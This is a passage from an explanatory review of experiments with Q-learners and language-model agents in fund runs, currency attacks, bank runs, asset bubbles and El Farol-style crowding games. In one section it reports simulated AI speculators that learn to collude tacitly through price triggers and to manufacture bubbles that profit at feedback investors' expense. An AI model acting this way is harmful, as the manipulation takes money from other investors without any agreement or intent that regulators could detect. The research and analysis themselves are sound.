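Anand and colleagues report a clear mapping from beliefs to decisions, but their method makes such a mapping likely. They gave the second model the decision and told it to build a causal chain ending in that decision, so the model would tend to find a fitting belief even if the reasoning had shifted between several. A stricter test would hide the decision and ask the second model to predict it from the belief. The break-even numbers are better evidence that the reasoning matters, because anyone can check them against the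 formula.

### What private signals change

Private signals brought the language models' beliefs together. At θ = 0.55, with errors of up to 0.05, all 30 models reasoned that the others would redeem if their signals fell below some cutoff, and they worked out where an investor would be indifferent. In the round that Anand and colleagues describe, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, because their signals differed. The models had agreed on a rule, which still produces different actions when θ is near the cutoff. (The global-game formula predicts about 22 redemptions here, so the fit is loose at this point, though one round is a small sample.)

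The prompt for this version specifies that all values of θ are equally likely and that the investors' errors are independent and uniform. This is almost a textbook definition of a global game, and some of the models identified it as one. They may have applied a known solution, which would also explain their agreement. Real investors rarely receive such a precise description of what other people know. Anand and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a plain-language prompt, and they expect beliefs to vary more if that prompt doesn't explain how the signals work.

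A Q-learner acts on the average payoffs it has learned for each of 75 coarse readings, without a description to reason from. When signals are noisy, some investors see bad signals and redeem even though θ is fairly high. Their redemptions reduce what the others earn by staying, so the others lower their estimates of the payoff from staying and start to redeem at higher signals too. Default risk ends in a full run, but here the group settles into a lasting pattern in which some redeem and some stay.

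With errors of at most 0.01, Q-learners switched close to the predicted cutoff. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) for the ECB's research bulletin, therefore goes too far in describing them as unresponsive to private signals.

Signals and default risk also affect how much a fund benefits from holding assets that are easy to sell. Anand and colleagues varied the selling cost λ from 0.05 to 0.35. The language models made more unnecessary redemptions as the cost rose, much as the theory predicts. Q-learners that faced default risk and had precise signals redeemed at almost every θ, so a lower selling cost made little difference.

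### Q-learning speculators in a currency attack

Yang had two Q-learning speculators play Morris and Shin's currency-attack game, in which each decides whether to attack a fixed exchange rate. An attack costs 18 and earns θ if it succeeds, where θ now measures the pressure on the currency. Every attack fails if θ is below 0, one attacker is enough if θ is 100 or more, and both must attack if θ is in between. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and let the speculators learn until their strategies stopped changing. The figures here come from the November 2024 version of the paper, which Yang revised in June 2026.

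When θ was the same throughout a session, the traders almost always ended up attacking if it was above 36 and rarely if it was below. At 36, an attack breaks even against an opponent who attacks half the time, so this is the same risk-dominant rule that the Q-learners followed in the basic fund game. Yang contrasts this result with Kim and Palfrey's human participants, who rarely reached the crisis outcome. The comparison isn't very informative, because the Q-learners' crisis rate ranges from almost 0% to almost 100% depending on θ.

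In a second set of sessions, a new θ was drawn every round, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, and each trader received a private signal. The table shows the threshold signal above which traders attacked, so a lower threshold means more attacks. The theoretical and Q-learning thresholds are for signals sorted into 90 bins, while the human thresholds come from Szkup and Trevino's experiment, which used continuous signals.

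| Standard deviation of the signal error | Theory | Q-learners, learning rate 0.01 | Q-learners, learning rate 0.10 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.9 | 35.1 | 41.3 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 41.8 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 34.1 | 51.5 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 26.8 | 63.2 | 35.8 |

Yang bases the main conclusions on traders with the slower learning rate. When information is poor, these traders attack more readily than people do, so Yang warns that AI-driven crises are more likely in times of high uncertainty. They still attack less than they should in theory, and each could earn more by attacking at lower signals. Yang explains this by a mechanism much like the hot stove effect. If one trader doesn't attack at a signal of 20, the other finds that attacks at that signal tend to fail, lowers its estimate and stops attacking there.

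Yang suggests that Q-learners differ from people because they overestimate how likely the other trader is to attack when information is poor, while people underestimate it. The evidence is that the average learned value of attacking is higher when signals are noisy. This isn't very convincing, because the other trader really does attack more often in those sessions, so the higher value may be correct. The Q-learners also have no separate estimate of what the other trader will do.

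At the faster learning rate, the comparison reverses and Q-learners attack less often than people. With the noisiest signals, their threshold is 63 instead of 27, so they attack in about 40% of rounds instead of two thirds. The human threshold corresponds to attacking in about 60% of rounds. Even a learning rate of 0.05 gives a threshold of 37, slightly above the human one. Whether Q-learners are more dangerous than people in this game therefore depends on the learning rate, which the programmer chooses. Anand and colleagues used the faster rate.

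The two studies' results fit one pattern, although they seem to disagree about whether Q-learning causes crises. In both, Q-learners that react strongly to recent losses drift towards the option that always pays the same. In the fund, that option is to redeem, so the drift causes a run. The fixed-payoff option in the currency game is to refrain from attacking, so the drift protects the currency. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Yang, 2025), a set of discussion slides, sums up the currency result as Q-learners attacking less often and so avoiding crises.

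Public information affected the Q-learners differently from people. When both traders saw the same noisy signal (standard deviation 20), their threshold was 32.4, compared with 26.8 for private signals, and it varied about twice as much between sessions. Crises became rarer and harder to predict. In the experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, public information made people attack more and behave more consistently. This was probably because they could treat the signal as a focal point, whereas a Q-learner cannot know that the other trader sees the same signal.

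Yang also replaced the signals with random numbers unrelated to θ. When both traders saw the same number, they attacked regardless of its value. This means they were ignoring the number, although Yang counts it as coordination on irrelevant news. Always attacking is also sensible here, because two traders who do so earn about 36 per round on average. The results were more worrying when each trader saw its own random number. Some traders attacked at low values and held back at high ones, although the number contained no information about θ or the other trader. People, by contrast, tend to ignore irrelevant signals that are private and uncorrelated.

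### Language models as bank depositors

Neither experiment lets agents talk to each other, although depositors do during a real run. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents can communicate. Each depositor is a language model that receives information about the bank and messages from other depositors, then decides whether to withdraw and may write a post. The depositors differ in their tolerance for risk and in how much they trust social information compared with facts about the bank. Rajan and Ruaño tuned the network, in which a few depositors have very many contacts, to Twitter activity from March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

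The simulated bank pays withdrawals from cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. It can process a limited number of withdrawals per round, and heavy withdrawals raise a stress index. Withdrawals can lead to more withdrawals in two ways, because they weaken the bank and because posts about them alarm other depositors.

Rajan and Ruaño ran 4,900 combinations of settings and random seeds, along with full simulations using the language model. With the bank's condition held fixed, more connections among its depositors made runs more likely and faster. Trouble also spread between banks, and the risk of failure rose sharply once the rate of information spillover between them reached about 0.10. Shared depositors and a strong social network had little effect separately but a large one together. In a scenario with Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a regional bank, the simulation reproduced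 the order in which the banks had failed. Uninsured depositors in that scenario withdrew at much higher rates than insured ones.

The order of failures is the least persuasive of these results. A language model trained after March 2023 was almost certainly trained on accounts of Silicon Valley Bank failing first, First Republic following, and uninsured depositors leading the run. A depositor built on such a model might withdraw because of those accounts. Hiding the banks' names would not fully solve this, because a bank with large bond losses and mostly uninsured deposits is easy to identify. Better tests would swap the banks' balance sheets to see whether the order of failures also swaps, or use a model whose training data end before the collapse. The network also comes from the same month as the outcome, so the simulation's inputs contained some information about the result even if the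 model remembered nothing.

The findings about connections are less affected by what the model remembers of past bank runs, because they compare the same bank under different networks. Even if each simulated depositor's fear comes partly from that memory, the simulation can show how the network spreads it. But the exact tipping point depends on how strongly a depositor reacts to an alarming post, and a model that has read about a run fuelled by social media may react more strongly than a real depositor would.

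Rajan and Ruaño compared their depositors with people in a laboratory bank-run experiment, and the model reproduced the main qualitative patterns. When they tried to tune the model, its behaviour became less realistic, so they used it untuned. They describe the result as a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast.

Memorization is also a concern in the fund experiment. Anand and colleagues argue that models retrieving a known solution would not disagree with each other, but the economics literature contains several solutions for the middle range, and copies that retrieved different ones would disagree as these did. They also tested a prompt that removed all mention of funds and investors and left only actions A and B with the same payoffs, which is a more useful check. The models still failed to coordinate fully, which suggests that they weren't just reciting stories about fund runs.

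### What carries over to real markets

Goldstein (2026), in a presentation to the ECB's forum on central banking, argued that experiments with AI agents raise fewer doubts than experiments with people about whether their results hold outside the laboratory. The argument has some merit, because a program in a simulation could be the same one that trades in the market, while a student in a laboratory only stands in for a trader. But it holds only to the extent that researchers test the programs that firms use.

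The Q-learners in these studies are simple programs that choose between two actions, store only a table of averages and optimize only for the current round's payoff. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, but the figure doesn't show how much of it resembles Q-learning. Agents that plan ahead could behave quite differently. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) studies agents that anticipate the later effects of their current actions. The hot stove effect should also apply to any system that learns mainly from its own payoffs and stops testing options that have gone badly. It is less useful for predicting the behavior of systems that learn from market records, which also show what happened to investors who made the other choice.

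Training conditions also affect when a program withdraws from a fund. The Q-learners met the same partners in the same fund for 500,000 rounds, and defaults were routine. No real investor experiences that many crises, so a firm would have to simulate them, and the timing of its program's withdrawals would depend partly on how often the simulator produced a default.

The language models had the opposite problem, because they decided once and never saw a result. An investor in a real fund could look at last week's withdrawals and reconsider. Similar feedback might pull the divided models in the middle range towards one outcome, but these experiments can't show which one. Anand and colleagues propose letting language models learn through repeated play and mixing them with Q-learners. Mixing them seems especially important for markets. At θ = 0.8 with default risk, the Q-learners redeem and the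 language models stay, so in a mixed fund the language models would bear the cost of the Q-learners' mistake.

The language-model results also depend on wording. When the prompt left out the financial setting but kept the same payoffs, fewer investors redeemed and more of them expected the good outcome. Anand and colleagues suspect that talk of money triggers caution that models learn from training on human feedback. A version that told the story in plain language and let the models work out the payoffs gave about the same results as the original. All of these results come from one version of one model. Tiny numerical differences changed its decisions in the middle range, so a newer version could easily redeem more or less often there, and a fund manager would have to rerun the test to find out which.

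## Price bubbles among AI forecasters

An investor in the redemption game only has to predict whether others will leave. Someone who buys a share to sell it later has a harder problem, because the share will fetch whatever the next buyers think it's worth, and they will be thinking about the buyers after them. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared this to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and whoever comes closest to the average choice wins. A reader who wants to win ignores their own taste and picks the faces they expect others to pick, knowing the others are doing the same.

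### How many steps ahead to think

Economists use a guessing game to study how people reason about each other's reasoning. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If you expect random guesses, you expect an average of 50 and should name 33.33. If you expect the others to have worked that out, you should name 22.22. The next step gives 14.81, and the process ends only at 0, the game's equilibrium. The most common human answers reflect one or two steps of this reasoning, according to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025).

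When the winner is whoever names the number closest to two thirds of the average, a player who stops after a few steps of reasoning can beat one who reasons perfectly. Suppose three players name 50, three name 33.33 and three name 22.22. A tenth player reasons perfectly, assumes that everyone else does too, and names 0. The average is then 31.67, two thirds of it is 21.11, and the players who named 22.22 win. The tenth player could have won with 22.62, but only by knowing how many steps of reasoning the others would take.

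*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) measures this depth of reasoning with the level-k model, in which each player believes that all the others reason exactly one step less than they do. That belief can't be correct for every player, but a player who holds it can do well if the others do reason one step less.

The two-player version of the game doesn't test beliefs about others, because the smaller number always wins and 0 is the right answer against any opponent. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) uses this version, so a model that names 0 may have understood the rules without being good at predicting people. People can also misjudge how machines will play. Participants in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) tended to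 expect rational play from two early chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, but both named 50.

### A price made of forecasts

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave language models a market version of this problem. They recreated an experiment with human participants that Hommes and colleagues had published in 2008. Six forecasters each advise a pension fund for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and a bank account pays 5% interest, so the fundamental price is 3 / 0.05 = 60. In every period the forecasters predict the next period's price, and their predictions set the current one:

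price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The forecasters know the dividend and the interest rate, but not this equation or how many others there are. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and an error of 7 or more earns nothing.

This is the feedback line again, with a slope of about 0.95. If all six keep forecasting 70, the price is 69.52, and each still earns 1,294 points despite missing by 0.48. If one of them works out the fundamental price and forecasts 60 while the other five stay at 70, the price drops to 67.94. The five still earn 1,187 points each, while the one that forecast 60 misses by 7.94 and earns nothing. With the others at 70, its best forecast would have been 69.43.

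In the guessing game, each extra step of reasoning removes a third of the distance to the equilibrium. Here it removes less than 5%, so a forecaster who starts at 70 needs about 14 steps to reach 65.

The forecasts can even be exactly right while the price moves away from 60. Suppose everyone forecasts 70.50 for the next period. The current price is then 70. If everyone then forecasts 71.03, the next price is 70.50, as predicted. Economists call this a rational bubble. The distance from 60 grows by 5% per period, and the gain makes up for a dividend that is small relative to the price. At 70, the dividend of 3 and the gain of 0.50 add up to 3.50, which is exactly the 5% that the bank pays. Rational bubbles grow slowly, and one that started at 70 would reach only about 175 after 50 periods.

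A speculative bubble grows faster because forecasters extrapolate. If the last price was 100 and everyone, seeing a steep rise, forecasts 150 for the next period, the current price jumps to 145.71. Forecasters who follow the trend then predict well above 150. As long as the price's distance from 60 grows by more than 5% per period, the average forecast turns out too low, so forecasters who learn from their errors raise their forecasts further.

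The rise has to stop near 1,000 because the experiment rejects any higher forecast, which forecasters learn only when they try one. If all six forecast 1,000, the price is 955 and can't rise further, and the dividend is a return of just 0.3%. Perfectly rational forecasters would return to 60 at once, because nobody should hold the asset at 955. That lowers the highest price anyone should pay, and the same argument applies to each lower price until it reaches 60.

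A rational bubble does not hurt the forecasters, since they all earn 1,300 points, although it may hurt whoever buys the asset. A speculative bubble is a coordination failure among the forecasters, because they keep mispredicting the price when all of them could have earned the maximum by forecasting 60.

### Markets with a single model

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, with six copies of the same model in each market. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five models formed bubbles: o3 and o3-mini from OpenAI, two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and OLMO-Think from the research institute Ai2. The table compares them with the people in the original experiment. The average peak includes runs without a bubble.

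| Forecasters | Runs | Share with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from start to peak | Periods for price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |

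The other ten models never formed a bubble, but only three behaved as the theory of rational forecasting predicts. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5 Mini stayed very close to it. In the other seven models' markets, at least 79% of forecasters made systematically biased predictions. GPT-4o Mini, for example, overpriced the asset by 26% on average.

Both weak and strong models can produce a calm market. Saxena and colleagues think that a bubble needs forecasters who are good enough to project an accelerating trend but not good enough to settle on 60, and who are willing to predict big jumps. Some of the evidence is causal, because Qwen3-14B formed bubbles when its reasoning mode was on and none when it was off, with everything else the same.

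Saxena and colleagues also tested whether each bubble grew faster than a rational one. Most did, but the test confirmed faster growth in only one of o3's six bubbles. This is weak evidence that o3 behaved rationally. A rational bubble's distance from 60 grows by only about half in eight periods, so one that peaked at 810 would have had to start above 500. More likely, o3's price rose so abruptly that the test had few data points.

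### Six different models in one market

When a market contained only copies of one model, every model except Qwen3-32B either always formed a bubble or never did. The outcome was no longer predictable when Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed. Among their own copies, two of the six (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think) had always formed bubbles, two (R1-Llama and Gemma) had never formed bubbles but had made biased forecasts, and two (Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini) had stayed at or near 60.

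| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with most of the volatility in the first half | 30% |
| Bubble, after a fairly calm first half | 12% |
| Bubble, with volatility throughout | 10% |
| No bubble, but some volatility | 18% |
| No bubble and little volatility | 30% |

A bubble formed in just over half of the runs, even though only two of the six models were prone to bubbles. In 12% of runs, the market looked fairly stable for 25 periods before becoming unstable. These results give mixed support to the claim that a diversity of models protects markets, since this market was safer than one made up of Qwen3-14B but less safe than one made up of Gemini-3-Flash. This was also only one combination of models, and Saxena and colleagues found others that formed a bubble every time.

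The two strong models must have raised their forecasts too. The price went well above about 655, the highest it could have reached if they had kept forecasting 60 and the other four had forecast the 1,000 limit.

### A strong model among trend-followers

Saxena and colleagues placed one strong model at a time among five copies of Qwen3-14B to see how it would adapt. These markets always formed bubbles. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting the fundamental price of 60, then stopped when it no longer earned them points. This was sensible because the fundamental price is a good forecast only if the others use it too, and a forecaster that sticks to 60 earns nothing once the price passes 67.

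The models changed their forecasting strategies in different ways. GPT-5 Mini first blended the fundamental price with the trend and only later relied on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to work out how the other forecasters made their predictions, then predicted their next forecasts and based its own on those. This is the winning approach in the guessing game, where the best strategy is to think exactly one step further than the crowd.

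| Sixth forecaster | Its points per period | Points per period for each Qwen3-14B | Periods from start to peak | Periods for price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

With six copies of Qwen3-14B, the bubble took 6.6 periods to peak and 8.6 to lose half its value. Compared with this baseline, adding Gemini-3-Flash made bubbles sharper, and adding GPT-5 Mini made them more gradual. As a result, GPT-5 Mini earned less than the weaker models around it.

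This probably happens because each forecast helps set the price. A forecaster that lags behind the trend pulls the average back. In an extreme case, if five forecasters predict 1,000 and the sixth stays at 60, the price is 806 instead of the 955 it would be if all six predicted 1,000. The sixth forecaster's mistake steadies the market. When it learns to predict the others accurately, its forecast moves with theirs and no longer has that effect. The scoring does not reward a forecaster for holding the price down.

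Adding Gemini-3-Flash barely changed how fast bubbles grew (6.1 periods against 6.6) but made them collapse much sooner, presumably because it predicted that the others would reverse course. GPT-5 Mini mostly slowed the rise. A quick collapse hurts anyone still holding the asset, but the price also spends less time far from 60, so it isn't obvious that Gemini-3-Flash made this market worse overall.

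Gemini-3-Flash also had the advantage of prior information about the price equation. The prompt doesn't contain the equation, but the model's written justifications sometimes referred to it. When Saxena and colleagues asked the models directly, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could identify the original experiment, but the smaller models, including Qwen3-14B, could not. None could report how high the bubbles had gone, and Gemini-3-Flash didn't simply replay the published result. But it could draw on the fact that forecasts drive the price, which its companions apparently couldn't. Its lead would probably be smaller in a real market, where nobody can look up the price equation. Even with this help, it earned well under half of the 1,300 points available.

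A developer who tested Gemini-3-Flash only among its own copies would have seen a perfectly flat price and learned nothing about any of this.

### Why other studies found calmer traders

Earlier experiments suggested that language models would steady markets. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which 20 copies of a model buy and sell shares. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 periods, a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5%. All shares are bought back for 14 at the end. These terms keep a share's fundamental value at 14 throughout. The study also included 19 markets with people.

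The average human price had a root mean squared error of about 21 and was often more than double the fundamental value of 14. The error was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and crash, GPT-3.5's price kept rising, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the fundamental value before recovering. When all six models traded together, one of three markets had a noticeable bubble.

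The choice of models explains much of the difference from *Machine Spirits*. *Dissecting AI Trading* tested fourteen models in nearly the same trading market, and the results varied widely. By the same measure, prices were off by 10.7 with Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.2 with its successor, Llama 3.3 70B. When a market was split evenly between two models, the price error usually fell between those of the two models alone, but it was sometimes as large as with the more bubble-prone model alone. Testing only Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 would have suggested that AI traders are almost perfectly rational.

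Bubbles also depend on the form of the market. A trader who thinks a share worth 14 is too expensive at 20 can sell it and keep the difference, whereas a forecaster in the same position scores zero. The guaranteed buyback also gives traders a firm reason to trust the fundamental value. Both features should make trading markets more stable than forecasting markets, but they aren't enough by themselves to prevent bubbles, since people formed large ones in both. GPT-4o Mini never formed a bubble as a forecaster but was off by 10.3 as a trader, so a model's tendency to form bubbles in one market is a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

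The two sets of results conflict less than their summaries suggest. Twelve of the 15 models that Saxena and colleagues tested overpriced the asset less than people did. Most of the models in these studies can fairly be described as "calmer than humans" when they trade among copies of themselves, but it isn't safe to assume this of any particular model or of a mixture of models.

### When the speculators create the trend

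Gemini-3-Flash exploited a trend that the other forecasters would have created without it. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied trading algorithms that learn to create such trends themselves. Their simulated market, as Dou describes it, includes "positive-feedback investors", who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs whose limited means keep them from fully correcting the price. It also includes a few speculators with private information about the asset's value. These speculators are Q-learners that also plan ahead.

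Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains how AI speculators learn to create price bubbles. Suppose that good news raises a share's value from 100 to 105 (the numbers are illustrative). The speculators all buy heavily and push the price to 112. Feedback investors see it rising and buy too, which takes it to 118. The speculators then sell to them as the price returns to 105, and whoever bought near the top takes the loss. The speculators can do the same in reverse after bad news.

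Cooperation of this kind should be hard to sustain. At 118, each speculator would do better by selling before the others, so the plan is most likely to break down when the bubble is largest. Punishing a speculator who deviates is also difficult if no large bubble has formed. The algorithms nevertheless found working strategies without communicating. These strategies build on price triggers, which Goldstein describes in connection with an earlier study of collusion by the same team. In that study, each speculator traded cautiously until the price crossed a threshold, which indicated that another had become too aggressive, and then traded aggressively as well. Each algorithm could infer enough about the others from the price that they didn't need messages. The planning algorithms use a more elaborate, "compounded" version and settle on creating bubbles when there is a lot of feedback trading.

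The Wharton speculators' bubble is manipulation rather than a coordination failure, because they gain from it. They correctly anticipate one another's behavior, and their profit comes from investors who expect the rise to continue. Better forecasts would help those investors only by taking that profit away from the speculators. In the forecasting market, by contrast, everyone would have been better off without the bubble. Even Gemini-3-Flash earned 536 points when it could have had 1,300.

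The bubbles in *Dissecting AI Trading* are somewhere in between. The dividends, interest and buyback don't depend on the price, so a bubble only moves money between traders. During bubbles, the agents wrote openly about chasing momentum and riding the bubble, which pays only if someone else buys later at a higher price. They couldn't all be right, so at least some had mismatched expectations. But none of them needed a partner or a plan to push the price up.

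Brown (2025) objected to the team's earlier study in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asking how there could be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Goldstein answers that regulators look for communication or intent because people have trouble colluding without them, whereas the algorithms can collude without either. Brown has a point about blame, but the feedback investors lose the same amount whether or not anyone intended it. The manipulation may also be hard to recognise, because it starts with buying on real good news, as any informed trader would.

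The Bank of England's financial policy committee warned that trading programs might learn that volatility is profitable and act to cause it, as reported in Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*.

The evidence for this behaviour so far comes from simulation, and the strategy works only if enough investors chase rising prices. Some of these investors could be language models. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, an extra percentage point of return in the latest period raised the agents' expected return by 0.12 points for the current period and by 0.61 points over a ten-period horizon. A trader with such expectations would buy into the rise that the planning algorithms create, and would expect it to continue long after the algorithms had started to sell.

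## Self-defeating expectations, crowding and overload

Forecasts can defeat themselves when agents compete for limited room, unlike in a bubble, where forecasts of a high price help to produce one. If many drivers expect to find a free charging point, they all go there and find a queue. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave this problem its standard form in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Suppose 100 people decide each week, without consulting each other, whether to go. An evening there is worth 1 if at most 60 people come and −1 if more do, and staying home is worth 0. Everyone knows how many came in past weeks.

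Like the two vans, these people can share a probability without making it false, but a definite forecast becomes false if they all trust it. More data or a better model wouldn't help, because all 100 go if the forecast is 60 or less, and nobody goes if it is higher.

If each person goes with a probability of about 0.60, anyone who goes is equally likely to find the bar pleasant or unpleasant. Going is then worth no more on average than staying home, so nobody gains by changing their behavior. This equilibrium is a poor one because the bar is too full nearly half the time. The group would do best with a probability of about 0.5, which earns each person 0.48 a week. But when everyone else goes half the time, the bar is pleasant in 98% of weeks, so each person would gain by going every time.

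Arthur's bar-goers use simple rules to predict attendance rather than calculating probabilities. Each keeps several rules and uses whichever has been most accurate lately, as Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) explain in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*. If everyone predicted the same attendance as last week, the bar would alternate between 100 people and none. Suppose instead that 60 people use this rule and 40 expect the opposite of last week. After a quiet week, the 60 go and the 40 stay home, so the bar is exactly full, and this repeats every week. The 40 keep predicting a crowd that never comes, but if even one of them corrected the forecast and went, the bar would be too crowded. In Arthur's model, they eventually abandon a rule that is always wrong, so attendance hovers around 60 but never settles there.

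The minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997, reduces this to a choice between two sides. An odd number of agents each pick a side, and those on the less popular side win, so at most 50 of 101 agents can win a round. Each agent sees which side won in recent rounds and has a few lookup tables that specify a choice for every possible history. A memory of three rounds gives 8 possible histories and so 256 possible tables. The agent keeps score for all its tables, including those it isn't using, and follows the best one. When a table does well, the agents that hold it switch to it and crowd onto the same side, which makes that side more likely to lose. The split stays close to even only if the agents' tables are different enough.

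### How correlation causes overload

The effect of similar agents can be calculated. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, start with N agents that each go with probability p. One agent's choice has a variance of p(1 − p). If any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds ρp(1 − p). The variance of total attendance is therefore

N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

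Average attendance is still Np, but the swings around it grow with ρ. For 100 agents with p = 0.5 and a capacity of 60, a bell-shaped approximation gives these results:

| Correlation between two agents | Standard deviation of attendance | Share of rounds with overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 12.2 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 22.8 | 32% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to detect by comparing two agents, but across 100 agents it almost doubles the variance in how many go, because there are so many pairs. Negative correlation reduces the variance. At ρ = −1/99 it is zero and exactly 50 agents go every time, which a coordinated lottery can achieve but independent choices can't.

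The overload rate also depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose all 100 agents follow the same coin toss in one round out of five and choose independently in the rest. The correlation is 0.2, and overload occurs in about 11% of rounds. Now suppose each agent has a 45% chance in every round of following a shared coin toss instead of its own. The correlation is again 0.2, but overload occurs in half of rounds. To predict the overload rate, an operator who has measured the correlation also needs to know which of these patterns produced it.

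### Whether smarter agents do worse

Mori and Johnson tested language models in a small version of El Farol, with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the capacity, the number of players and recent attendance, and most had a personality prompt such as "optimist" or "risk-averse". An agent scored +1 for going when there was room or staying home when there wasn't, and −1 otherwise.

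With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Agents that decided by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can behave less intelligently as a group.

The comparison of model sizes is weak evidence for this because the runs also differed in their personality prompts and in how they randomized choices, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. In groups of three larger models with a capacity of one, risk-averse agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimists in 89%. The difference between these personalities is more than three times the difference between larger and smaller models, so a few extra optimists in the larger-model runs could have produced the result.

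The random baseline is also a planner's rule. Each of the N agents goes with probability C/N, where C is the capacity, so that average demand matches capacity. But Mori and Johnson told the language models to maximize their own scores, which calls for a different probability. Suppose there are three agents, a capacity of one, and each agent goes with probability p. Going wins if neither of the others goes, which has probability (1 − p)², and staying home wins if both of the others go, which has probability p². These are equal at the symmetric equilibrium, p = 0.5, which overloads the system half the time, compared with 26% of the time under the planner's rule.

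The same calculation for four agents and a capacity of two gives p ≈ 0.65 and overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore slightly below the equilibrium rate, and incentives could explain about 26 of the 41 points between the larger models and the baseline. The scoring rule is also unusual, because an agent that stays away from an overloaded system earns as much as one that gets served, whereas a car that avoids a jammed charging station still needs to charge.

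The optimists probably overloaded the capacity mainly because every agent went too often. Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning synchronizes the agents, but their diversity measure implies typical correlations of only about 0.06 to 0.14 in groups of three with the same personality. Three fully independent agents that each go 80% of the time would overload a capacity of one in 90% of rounds, about as often as the optimists did.

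Two of the study's figures also conflict. With four agents and a capacity of two, an overload requires at least three requests. An overload rate of 72.5% therefore means that the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a cluster of 42 agents whose average is 20.6%. Even if the other 23 had never taken part in an overload, the cluster's average would be above 20.6%. The two figures can't describe the same runs, so the 72.5% needs checking.

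Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, cites this result to support a broader claim. Johnson's own experiments use seven agents built on tiny models of at most 410 million parameters. The more "sophisticated" populations have models that differ, adapt to rewards and form groups, so the experiments don't compare better and worse reasoners. Sophistication increased overload when capacity was below about half the number of agents and reduced it above that level.

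The simplest agents, however, choose at random, and Johnson set their probability of seeking a place to C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. With one place for seven agents, they overload the system about 26% of the time because that probability already accounts for the scarcity. The most sophisticated agents don't know the capacity, and they overload the system 91.5% of the time. Knowing the capacity probably matters more here than sophistication does.

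Very simple programs also fail at sharing. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had Q-learners compete for a prize that only one of them could win in full, so taking turns was the best arrangement. On one measure of turn-taking, the Q-learners scored 34% to 74% below agents that acted at random. Common fairness scores were still often above 0.9, because they measure how much each agent wins in total, not when it wins.

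### What agents see of each other

Agents that can talk and change their minds have an easier task than Arthur's bar-goers, because they can leave when the bar fills up. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. The agents had no assigned goal and could message others nearby. They didn't know how many agents were in the bar, but those inside could tell whether it was crowded.

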